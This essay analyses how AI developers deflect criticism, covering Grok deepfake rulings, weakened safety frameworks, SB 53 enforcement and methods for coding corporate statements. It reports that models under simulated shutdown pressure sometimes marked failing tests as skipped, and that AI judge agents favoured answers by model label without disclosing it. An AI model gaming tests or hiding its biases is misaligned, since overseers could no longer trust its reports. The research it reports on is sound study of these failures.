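*Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a case in which the Amsterdam District Court tested xAI's denials. Two Dutch organizations, the online abuse center Offlimits and a victim support group, brought the case. xAI's lawyers said that the company had put stringent safeguards in place by January 20 and rejected any suggestion that Grok still allowed users to generate sexual abuse images. Offlimits showed the court a sexualized video of a real person that it had made with Grok from a single photo on March 9, the day the companies sent it a categorical denial.

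As a plaintiff, Offlimits plainly wanted to win, but its motives did not discredit the video. The court also noticed that xAI argued both that Grok could no longer generate child abuse material and that nobody could fully guarantee this. It rejected the argument that liability lay with users. On March 26 it ordered xAI and X to stop, with a penalty of €100,000 a day for each defendant that did not comply.

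Karadeglija (2026) reports in *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* that Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that the deepfakes had broken the country's privacy law. The investigation concluded that X and xAI had launched the tool without sufficient protections or an adequate assessment, according to *Grok, X et xAI épinglés au Canada pour des deepfakes sexualisés* (Junet, 2026). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes a similar gap in Europe, where X must assess the risks of its services every year but did not mention Grok as a risk in any of its three reports. If the companies did not properly assess the danger, an assessment could hardly have influenced the launch.

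Other cases are unresolved. The European Commission opened an investigation in January and had not concluded it by early December. Ofcom began deciding in October whether X had met its legal duties, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom narrowed its investigation after X fixed a problem with its age checks. In February it had announced that the law did not let it investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. A regulator looking for any excuse to censor would have had little reason to publicize that limit, though this is not evidence about the motives of British ministers.

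In November, Virginia and Oregon sued X and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which had bought xAI in February. The states allege that Grok's designers deliberately kept its safeguards weak to attract users, according to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice* (2026), a summary of a *Wired* report. They also cite safety instructions to "presume good faith" and not to assume that "teenage" or "girl" meant a minor. These are allegations. The full instructions and their dates would show what xAI had considered.

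SpaceX told investors more than xAI had told journalists. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that SpaceX, in the filing for its stock market listing, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million. The figure shows that the company took the accusations seriously as a business matter, but it is not an admission, because a company may have to disclose a possible loss from claims it considers unfounded.

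### OpenAI's demands on nonprofits

A company can also investigate its critics' motives through the courts. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued it over its plan to change its nonprofit structure, and OpenAI countersued in April 2025. During the case, OpenAI subpoenaed outside groups that had criticized the plan. NBC News reported in October 2025 that at least seven nonprofits had received subpoenas.

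One was Encode, a small group that campaigns for AI regulation. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had served him at home, and that OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. At the time, Encode was supporting SB 53, a California AI safety bill. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had demanded information about the group's funding and everyone it had spoken to about the restructuring. Both groups denied that Musk funded them.

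OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position in the lawsuit. He said this raised fair questions about who was funding the group, and that subpoenas were a normal part of litigation.

Kwon's explanation is relevant to whether the subpoenas were justified. If Musk had secretly funded a campaign against OpenAI, that would have mattered to the countersuit and given readers reason to treat the campaigners' testimony more cautiously. But it would not have settled whether the restructuring was consistent with OpenAI's charitable purpose, which state attorneys general were examining for themselves.

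The breadth of the demands is harder to explain. OpenAI could have answered the funding question by asking for records of payments from Musk and people connected with him, without asking for messages to legislators. Lawyers often start with a broad request and expect to negotiate, so breadth alone doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone. But even a subpoena sent in good faith can require a lot of time and legal fees from a small nonprofit. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also expressed concern, writing publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

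### Accusations of regulatory capture

Companies that warn about AI face attacks on their motives too. In October 2025 David Sacks, then advising the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", that is, of using fear to bend regulation to its own advantage. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a similar charge the next month, after Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to automate much of an espionage campaign. When a US senator responded to the report with alarm, LeCun told him that he was "being played" by people who used "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence.

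Amodei answered this kind of criticism in a statement that October. He said that Anthropic had supported exempting companies with annual revenue below $500 million from SB 53, and that it had no reason to harm startups because it sold its models to many of them.

The concern about regulatory capture is reasonable. If complying with a rule costs $2 million a year, that is 0.4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million but 20% for one that earns $10 million. An exemption for small companies largely addresses this concern, though a rule could still favor its sponsor over a large competitor or over developers that publish their models' weights. An overseer can check for such favoritism by reading the rule and estimating who would pay.

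Anthropic's motives for seeking regulation don't settle whether the danger is real. LeCun's employer, Meta, also had an interest, since it had released open models that strict rules might have restricted. Some security researchers objected more usefully that Anthropic's espionage report lacked the technical details others would need to check it. Anthropic could answer that objection by publishing more evidence about the hacking, but this wouldn't answer a charge of bad motives.

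Sacks was a government official, so his remark was not a developer's neutralization. The same charge would be a neutralization if a developer used it to avoid answering a safety objection to its own product. Anthropic would make the same mistake if it dismissed everyone who opposed its proposals as reckless or self-interested.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in autumn 2026 is harder to classify. After *The Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on October 1, OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The researchers then published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. On October 9 the company called their conduct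 a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Chan's Associated Press report, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

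The critics' conduct matters to whether the dismissals were fair, even though a company that attacks a critic's conduct is usually changing the subject. OpenAI has good reasons to protect information about security flaws, customers and unreleased models, and an employee with admirable motives can still break a rule that protects it. Balesni's explanation is also a claim about motive, and outsiders should hold it to the same standard as OpenAI's.

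Both sides could be partly right. The researchers may have broken a policy that OpenAI rarely enforces, and managers may have enforced it this time because the researchers had become inconvenient. Or the policy may be so broad that nobody could do Korbak's job without breaking it.

The two sides' public statements don't establish what happened. By October 9, OpenAI had not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled or which rule each of them broke. Its silence is weak evidence against the company, because employers often have legal reasons not to discuss former staff. The researchers may also be unable to publish the messages that would support their account.

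An overseer with access to the records could compare the messages with the written policy and with the instructions the researchers had received about METR. METR could say what material it received and whether it had asked for it. It would be especially useful to know how OpenAI had treated other employees who shared similar material, including any whose disclosures helped the company. OpenAI's account would be more credible if it had dismissed them too, but if it had only warned them, it would need to explain the difference.

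In their letter, the researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors into the company, and to preserve the ability to monitor its most advanced models. They feared that the company's handling of the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. Even if all three researchers broke the rules, OpenAI would still have to answer these concerns, and it could start by reporting which outside monitors it has admitted and what they are allowed to see.

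## Vague and rewritten safety standards

A developer can avoid breaching a standard by keeping it vague or by rewriting it. If it has promised only that it "may" run a safety test, it can skip the test without breaking a promise. The same is true if it promised to run the test but deleted that promise a week before launch. The developer doesn't have to dispute any facts or blame anyone. In Kaptein and van Helvoort's model, this falls under negating the norm.

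Developers can have legitimate reasons to rewrite safety standards or word them vaguely. People who write rules for a new technology will get some of them wrong, and keeping a useless test for consistency doesn't make anyone safer. A developer also can't list every safeguard it will need for a model that doesn't exist yet.

A change to a safety standard may be a neutralization if the developer still professes the norm it has weakened on paper. An overseer should compare a launch with the previous version of the framework as well as the current one, especially if the change came shortly before the launch. On May 14, 2025, for example, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its next level of security had to withstand. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected at that level. Stopping a determined insider is very hard, so the narrower standard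 may have been more realistic. But the change also meant that weak security against such insiders would not breach Anthropic's policy.

### SaferAI's study of twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) measures how much these documents commit companies to do. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100% and gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will".

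Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, xAI scored 16%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion would score 54%.

| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
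| Treating risks, for example with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Since at least one company promises each of these practices, the immaturity of the science can't explain the whole gap. It explains the least about governance, where other industries have long had risk committees and internal auditors. But a promise is easier to make if a company's models are too weak to trigger it, and companies outside the five leading developers had the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria.

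The frameworks lack precision. No company stated what probability of a given harm it would accept. OpenAI came closer than most by defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it did not say how likely such harm would have to be before it would stop a release. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions such as pausing development.

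The study's main limit is that a company's published framework may not match its practice, so scores would be too low for careful companies with terse frameworks and too high for careless ones with detailed frameworks. Overly high scores are a realistic concern because the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research showing that AI companies kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently, doing best on measures such as watermarking and worst on protecting model weights. Stelling and colleagues also checked whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was good. They acknowledge that scoring involves judgment and that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%.

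Rankings also depend on what the graders consider. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in this study, but AI Lab Watch, which also considers research and other safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. This study's scores are best understood as measuring how much an outsider could hold each company to.

### What xAI changed

Two companies revised their frameworks during the research, so the researchers could compare versions. One was xAI, which published its *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) in February and a final *Risk Management Framework* (2025) in August. It has since replaced that document twice, with the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) in December and a new *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) that took effect on June 30. The August and December versions have the same wording on the points in the table.

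| Subject | February 2025 draft | August and December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning the police of an imminent threat | xAI "would immediately notify" them | xAI "may notify" them if it decides this is warranted | xAI will send authorities the incident reports that the law requires |
| Shutting down a system that makes a catastrophe more likely | xAI "would" do so temporarily | xAI "may" do so temporarily | xAI "may" do so temporarily |
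| Outside experts attacking the safeguards | Promised | Not promised | Not promised |
| Answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions | No limit | Fewer than 1 in 20 | No limit |
| Dishonest answers on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure | Placeholder, "e.g. <50%" | Fewer than 1 in 2 | No limit |

Now that xAI has changed "would" to "may", nothing it does in an emergency could breach those sentences, whether or not it calls the police. In the draft, xAI also wrote that safeguards are adequate "only if" a model's benchmark scores are within stated thresholds. In August, it wrote instead that the need for some safeguards "may depend" on benchmark performance.

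But the August version also added two firm limits when it dropped the draft's table of capability thresholds. That table contained only placeholders, such as "X% (e.g. 30%)" for a hacking benchmark, and xAI said it would choose the real numbers later. Stelling and colleagues overstate what xAI had promised when they describe the placeholders as specific thresholds that the final version removed. Their study also reports that no company set a measurable limit for its safeguards against misuse, which is hard to reconcile with the limit of 1 in 20.

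Firm limits can also be lax. If a model answers 5% of restricted questions, and each answer is independent, someone who asks ten has about a 40% chance of getting at least one answer. The MASK limit would permit a model that lied 49% of the time. Even so, outsiders could check models against these limits. By June 2026 xAI had removed both, and it wrote that its final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

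The June version is stronger in other ways. xAI added manipulation to the risks it covers, promised a full risk assessment at least once a year, and said it will proceed only if the risks are "acceptable". But xAI sets no numerical threshold for "acceptable" and decides for itself whether a model qualifies. The framework also mentions risk tiers without defining where each begins. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades companies on more than their frameworks, moved xAI from fourth to seventh in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) and gave it a failing grade.

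### Grok 4 and a promise nobody made

The release of Grok 4 in July 2025 shows how vague wording can mislead even careful readers. Stelling and colleagues write that xAI released the model without a system card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. They add that the model's hacking ability exceeded the thresholds in the February draft, the only version at the time.

But xAI had written in the draft only that it "may publish" such results, and the thresholds were placeholders. The draft also applied only to future models "not currently in development". According to a data disclosure that xAI attached to its December framework, Grok 4 began training around September 2024, five months before the draft. Read literally, the draft did not cover Grok 4, so the launch did not breach it.

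xAI had also said in February that it planned to release an updated version within three months, but it took six. If it had finished on time with firm thresholds that covered all new models, Grok 4 would have had a standard to meet. The delay could have been ordinary lateness, and nothing public shows that xAI timed it around the launch. Readers had still seen a public document full of safety benchmarks and reasonably took it for a commitment. A developer that wants the credit for a commitment should state which of its next models the commitment covers.

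### What Google DeepMind changed

Google DeepMind replaced version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* with version 3.0 in September 2025. Stelling and colleagues found the new version less specific in several places.

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| When AI speeds up AI research dangerously | Progress accelerates substantially "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | Progress accelerates substantially "from historical rates" |
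| The written argument that a model is safe | Google DeepMind "will" update it through further testing and new threat models | Google DeepMind "may" update it if monitoring after release makes this necessary |
| Who reviews decisions | Three named councils | The "appropriate governance function" |
| Dangerous hacking ability | Two thresholds with numerical benchmarks | One general definition |

Version 3.0 also let Google DeepMind take competitors' models into account when judging whether a risk is acceptable.

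The company described the revision differently. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, wrote that it drew on lessons from earlier versions and had "sharpened" the definitions of dangerous capabilities to identify the most critical threats. They also described real additions, including a threshold for harmful manipulation and safety reviews before large internal deployments of models that could accelerate AI research. But replacing "2x from 2020–2024 rates" with "historical rates" makes a definition less precise. Flynn and colleagues did not mention that change or explain why the named councils no longer appeared.

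In April 2026 Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which reversed part of the trend. It added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, to catch less extreme risks earlier. It also added a section on governance structure. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, reports that the company also committed to stronger security against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

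Small edits to a safety framework may matter as much as large ones. In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that it would consider a model's risk acceptable "if, for example" its safeguards had reduced the danger enough. Version 3.1 deleted "for example", which turned an illustration into a condition. It also added an exception that lets the company skip the full capability assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. Because the first change tightens the framework and the second loosens it, it is hard to say whether the framework has become stricter overall, even with both versions side by side.

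### Innocent explanations and change logs

A company may have good reasons to make a framework less specific. It may have learned that a threshold measured the wrong thing, or its models may have changed so much that it should expect to revise its rules. Between December 2025 and June 2026, for example, xAI went from reporting that its models were worse at hacking than a human professional to warning that frontier models could meaningfully help attackers.

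A company might also shorten the public document to keep it simple, while its staff follow a longer one. Secrecy can be legitimate too, because an attacker who knew exactly which questions trigger a safeguard could try to avoid them.

These explanations fit some edits better than others. Secrecy might explain why a company removed a list of test topics, but it hardly explains why xAI no longer promises to call the police, or why Google DeepMind stopped naming its review councils. Learning might explain why xAI dropped its limit of 1 in 20, but then one would expect a better limit to replace it.

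Stelling and colleagues point out that without a change log, outsiders can't tell whether a company changed its standards for these reasons or quietly weakened them. They cite Anthropic's public reasoning for rewriting its policy in February 2026 as evidence that companies can explain such changes. Google DeepMind's framework has a section headed "Past Updates and Changes", but xAI's June 2026 framework has no comparable section.

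A useful log would show the old and new wording, and give the date of the decision and the name of the person who approved it. It would then support the particular reason the company gives:

- If the reason is learning, the log should identify the test result or incident that exposed the problem, and what replaced the old rule.
- If it is simplification, the log should state that the longer rule remains in force internally and let an auditor confirm this.
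- If it is secrecy, the log should explain how publication would help an attacker and name a regulator that holds the full text.

For every change, the log should also state whether any model close to release would have failed the old rule. An invented entry might read: "On March 3 we removed the 5% limit on restricted answers. Outside biologists had found that a third of the test questions were harmless. We now allow no more than 2% on a corrected test. Our next model, due in May, scores 4% on the old test and 1% on the corrected one." The model would have passed the old rule, so a reader could see that the company did not change the rule so that the model could launch. If the model had scored 9% on the old test, the change might still be right, but an overseer should ask to see the biologists' findings and when they delivered them.

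### How a voluntary framework becomes law

Until recently, a developer that broke its own safety framework risked little more than embarrassment. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it, and forbids them from misleading the public about their compliance. Under the law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

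Developers must review the framework at least once a year and update it within 30 days of a material change, according to the National Law Review. They must also publish a justification for the change, so the law now requires part of what a good change log contains. According to the law firm O'Melveny, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and regularly report to a state agency on the risks from models they use internally. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

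California doesn't choose the thresholds. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the power to check them. It lists how detailed frameworks should be among the design choices California still faces. Stelling and colleagues note that it is also unclear what would violate a framework. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks.

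The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and a company can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice. The Code requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a framework that includes measurable risk tiers and a change log explaining how and why the company made each update. So the AI Office may hold explanations and numbers that xAI left out of the public version of its framework, which takes much of its terminology from the Code.

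Meeting these requirements doesn't make a model safe. METR (2025) published a model framework based mainly on the Code and partly on SB 53, and warned that it did not believe the text "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

### The incentive to promise less

SB 53 penalizes a developer for breaking its own framework, so a developer can reduce its liability by promising less. Suppose a framework promises 30 specific tests for every release, and the developer releases ten models a year. If its staff miss 1% of these 300 tests, the developer commits three violations and could owe up to $3 million. If the framework said "may" instead of "will", the developer would owe nothing for missing the same tests.

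Some companies now keep their legal commitments in a separate document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies "relevant parts" of its approach to specific regulatory obligations, while its older Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025 in addition to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Separate documents may help regulators find what they need. They could also limit penalties to breaches of the shorter list of commitments, if courts decide that only the compliance document is binding.

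xAI's revisions don't fit a simple story in which the law drove the promises down. In December 2025, in its first version written for SB 53, xAI kept both numerical limits. It also adopted the law's figure of 50 deaths or serious injuries in place of its own figure of more than 100 deaths, which is stricter. It dropped the limits six months later, and the fear of penalties is only one possible reason.

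A legal minimum would weaken the incentive, because no developer could promise less. But lawmakers might write a test into law that is obsolete within a year. Anthropic, which would have to comply, has argued for minimum standards made up of "flexible, lightweight requirements". A law could leave the choice of test to the developer and still require a number, a date and the name of whoever can stop a release.

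### Enforcement so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused the company of releasing the model without the safeguards against deception and sabotage that the framework required at that level.

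OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had clarified the meaning in the system card. It interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model can also work independently for long periods, and it judged that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests and expert judgment. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for independent work.

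OpenAI's interpretation may be what the framework's drafters meant, but OpenAI published it with the model, when it had an obvious interest in a favorable reading. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, because that party could have written it clearly. An overseer could similarly accept a developer's favorable reading of its framework only if the developer published that reading before it knew which model would benefit. The attorney general's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As of early December 2026, California does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53.

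The California Attorney General's November suit against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face relies on older laws. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not apply to the attack, which Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considered a mistake. Xinhua reports that the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the unfair competition law, along with any profits from the violations. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million, 400 times as much as one of these penalties.

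The suit could still affect how companies write about safety. It accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Unfair competition law can apply to such claims wherever a company makes them. If California wins on that ground, a developer would gain less by moving its promises from its framework to a blog post. It might also make fewer promises overall.

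## Coding company statements reliably

People who write about corporate excuses tend to quote the most striking ones. Such quotations can illustrate a technique, but they can't show how often companies use it or whether one company uses it more than its competitors. To find that out, researchers have to code a large set of statements, which means labeling each one according to fixed rules.

### Choosing the statements

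A researcher should decide which statements to include before reading them. Otherwise critics and company press offices can each pick the sentences that suit them. A workable rule might include every launch post, system card and safety framework that five named companies published in 2026. The sample would then also contain releases nobody criticized, which are useful for comparison. If a company writes in every launch post that harm is rare, the phrase is probably a habit rather than an answer to an accusation.

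The type of document also affects the result. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 18,229 filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission from 328 companies linked to at least one AI incident. They checked whether each company had warned investors about the kind of harm that occurred. The filings covered 67% of system failures, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Companies must disclose the risks that matter to investors, and harms to everyone else often cost the company nothing.

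Companies hardly mention harms to the public in these filings, so a researcher who coded only the filings would find few excuses for those harms. The filings also don't cover private companies, so Allmendinger and colleagues had to exclude OpenAI, although the incident databases linked it to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

### Claims and the codebook

Coders should label each claim separately. "Fewer than 1% of users were affected, and most of them had ignored our warnings" contains two claims, a possible denial of injury and a possible denial of the victim. If coders label whole posts instead, companies that write longer posts will look worse. If each claim has a 5% chance of being a neutralization, a post with 10 claims has a 40% chance of containing at least one, and a post with 50 claims has a 92% chance. Coders still need to see the surrounding text, so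 Allmendinger and colleagues gave their coders each sentence that mentioned AI along with the sentences around it.

A codebook defines each label and explains how to handle borderline cases. Its most important entry is the rule for when to use the label "not a neutralization", because coders who are looking for excuses tend to find them even where there are none. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), a study of moralizing language, found that many AI models flagged neutral descriptions as moralizing merely because they contained words such as "duty" or "responsibility", which AI companies use often.

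Coders could label a claim as a neutralization only if they can identify a norm the company accepts, an apparent breach of it, and words that give a reason the breach should count for less. The table applies this rule to invented claims.

| Claim | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The model refused 97% of dangerous requests" | None | It reports a result and excuses nothing |
| "We should have run that test, and we didn't" | None | It admits the breach without an excuse |
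| "We never promised to run that test" | None, if the framework in force that day contained no such promise | Without an accepted norm there is no breach to excuse |
| "We skipped the test because a competitor was about to launch" | Necessity | It admits a breach of the company's framework and gives a reason |
| "Only a handful of users saw the harmful replies" | Denial of injury | It plays down a harm the company had promised to prevent |

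A claim gets the same label whether it is true or false, and the last one might be perfectly accurate.

Researchers should try the codebook on a few statements outside the main set, revise it, and then stop changing it. If they add labels halfway through, they will have judged the first half of the statements by different rules. Requiring a quotation and a short explanation for every label, as Allmendinger and colleagues did, also helps others check the coder's work.

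### Hiding the company's name

A coder who dislikes a company may read its statements less charitably, so researchers should remove the names of companies, products and executives. They should also do this when the coder is an AI model. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked two AI agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to pick the best of four answers to each question. One model had written all the answers, but labels attributed them at random to four different models, so a fair judge would have picked each name 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code picked answers attributed to an Anthropic model, Claude Opus 3, 37% of the time, and those attributed to OpenAI's GPT-4o 26% of the time. Codex favored GPT-4o on general questions but not on the proofs.

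When the researchers told the agents to load only the data appropriate for a fair assessment, Claude Code's bias disappeared but Codex's did not. Telling them to load only the questions and answers, without the names, removed the bias in both. Neither agent told the user that the names had influenced its choices, so a researcher who read only their explanations would have missed the bias.

Company statements are harder to disguise than test answers. A reader who follows the industry will recognize a passage about refusing the Pentagon's terms as Anthropic's even with the name removed. Researchers can ask coders to guess the company after labeling each claim. If the guesses are usually right, the blinding has failed, and the researchers should report that.

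### Agreement beyond chance

If two people apply the same codebook separately and get very different results, the labels depend too much on who assigned them. The percentage of claims they agree on is a poor measure of reliability, because most claims are typically not neutralizations. Two coders who each flagged 5% of claims at random would still agree on about 90% of all claims.

Cohen's kappa measures how much two coders agree beyond what would be expected by chance. The formula is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed share of claims on which the coders agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

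| | Second coder flags it | Second coder doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder flags it | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| First coder doesn't | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 90 claims, so pₒ is 0.90. Each flags 15% of the claims, so by chance they would both flag 0.15 × 0.15 of the claims and both leave 0.85 × 0.85 unflagged, which makes pₑ 0.745. Kappa is therefore 0.155 / 0.255, or about 0.61. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as substantial agreement and higher values as almost perfect.

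*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes a weakness of kappa, which falls when one label dominates, even if the coders are careful. If the two coders had each flagged half the claims and still agreed on 90, kappa would have been 0.80. Researchers should therefore publish the whole table. Here, the table shows that the coders agreed on only 10 of the 20 claims that either of them flagged.

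High agreement also doesn't show that the coders are right, since they may make the same mistakes. Two AI models from the same developer are especially likely to do so because their training is similar. Both of the main coders in Allmendinger and colleagues' study were Claude models. More reassuringly, one of them agreed closely with a person who labeled 100 passages without seeing the model's answers (kappa = 0.89). *TACT* (2026), a method for coding text with AI, uses three models from different families and has people separately code a sample set aside at the start.

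### What the nine-rater test measured

The most direct evidence that people can apply such a scheme still comes from a test by Kaptein and van Helvoort. Nine raters sorted 30 examples and matched the original subtechnique in 85% of cases and the broader technique in 93%.

These percentages are not corrected for chance, but a correction would hardly change them, because a rater guessing among 60 subtechniques would be right less than 2% of the time. More than a third of the raters disagreed with the original label on two of the examples, and Kaptein and van Helvoort then revised the relevant descriptions. The percentages therefore apply to the earlier wording.

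The bigger limitation is that every example was a known neutralization, so the test could not reveal false alarms. A rater who labeled every statement a neutralization could have scored 100%.

A better test would mix known neutralizations with similar claims that are not neutralizations, such as replies by companies that a court later cleared because there had been no breach. It would also need to be larger, because even if raters wrongly flagged none of 30 such claims, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 10%, by the same calculation as for a safety test with no failures.

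### Why most flags can be wrong

A false-alarm rate of 10% can make a study's findings unreliable when rationalizations are uncommon. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 claims are rationalizations, meaning reasons it would have given whatever the evidence showed. A coder who catches 80% of the rationalizations and wrongly flags 10% of the other claims will flag 80 rationalizations and 90 other claims. Only 80 of the 170 flagged claims, or 47%, are rationalizations.

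| Claims that are rationalizations | Rationalizations caught | Other claims wrongly flagged | Flagged claims that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 47% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 53% |
| 10% | 80% | 2% | 82% |
| 2% | 80% | 10% | 14% |
| 50% | 80% | 10% | 89% |

Cutting false alarms to 2% would help a great deal, while catching every rationalization would barely help. Researchers could also count a claim as a rationalization only if two coders, working separately, both flag it. If the coders' errors were independent, together they would catch 64% of rationalizations and wrongly flag 1% of other claims, and 88% of the flagged claims would be rationalizations. In practice the same phrases will mislead both coders, so the improvement would be smaller.

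The calculation probably overstates the coder's accuracy. The wording of a claim may not reveal how the company made its decision, so a flag is only a reason to investigate.

A researcher who knows the coder's error rates can still estimate the share of claims that are rationalizations. The coder in the example flagged 17% of all claims. Subtracting the false-alarm rate and dividing by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate gives (17% − 10%) / (80% − 10%), which is the correct 10%. But to learn the error rates, the researcher needs a sample of claims whose status is already known, for example from internal records that came out in court.

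Comparisons between companies are riskier still. Suppose 10% of each company's claims are rationalizations, but the first company writes more about its mission, which coders often mistake for an appeal to higher loyalties. If coders catch 80% of the rationalizations at both companies but wrongly flag 15% of the first company's other claims and 5% of the second's, they will flag 21.5% of the first company's claims and 12.5% of the second's. A newspaper could then report that the first company makes excuses far more often, even though both do so at the same rate.

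### Coding the excuses of AI models

The October 2026 study by Ozer and Nti is a useful trial of automated coding, although the texts came from AI models, not companies. Ozer and Nti gave workplace dilemmas to seven models, two from Anthropic and one each from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Each dilemma had an honest option and a shortcut, such as marking a failing test as skipped so that the results looked clean, and the pressure ranged from none to a threat of shutdown. The models chose the shortcut in 1 of 700 answers when answering as themselves, and in 64 of 700 when the prompt told them to assume human impulses such as stress and self-preservation.

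Two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, then used a written codebook to code seven neutralization techniques in the answers given under human impulses. They did not see which conditions had produced each answer. A doctoral student separately coded 141 answers without seeing the models' names or their codes.

The student agreed with the AI coders on 98% of the labels, but kappa was only 0.81 with one and 0.82 with the other, because most answers contained no technique. Kappa between the two AI coders was 0.87 overall, ranging from 0.64 for condemning the critics to 0.94 for necessity. The student also settled 54 disputed labels and accepted 16 of them. Eleven of those were for condemning the critics, a label the Claude coder had rarely used, so an AI coder can evidently do well on average and still miss most cases of one technique.

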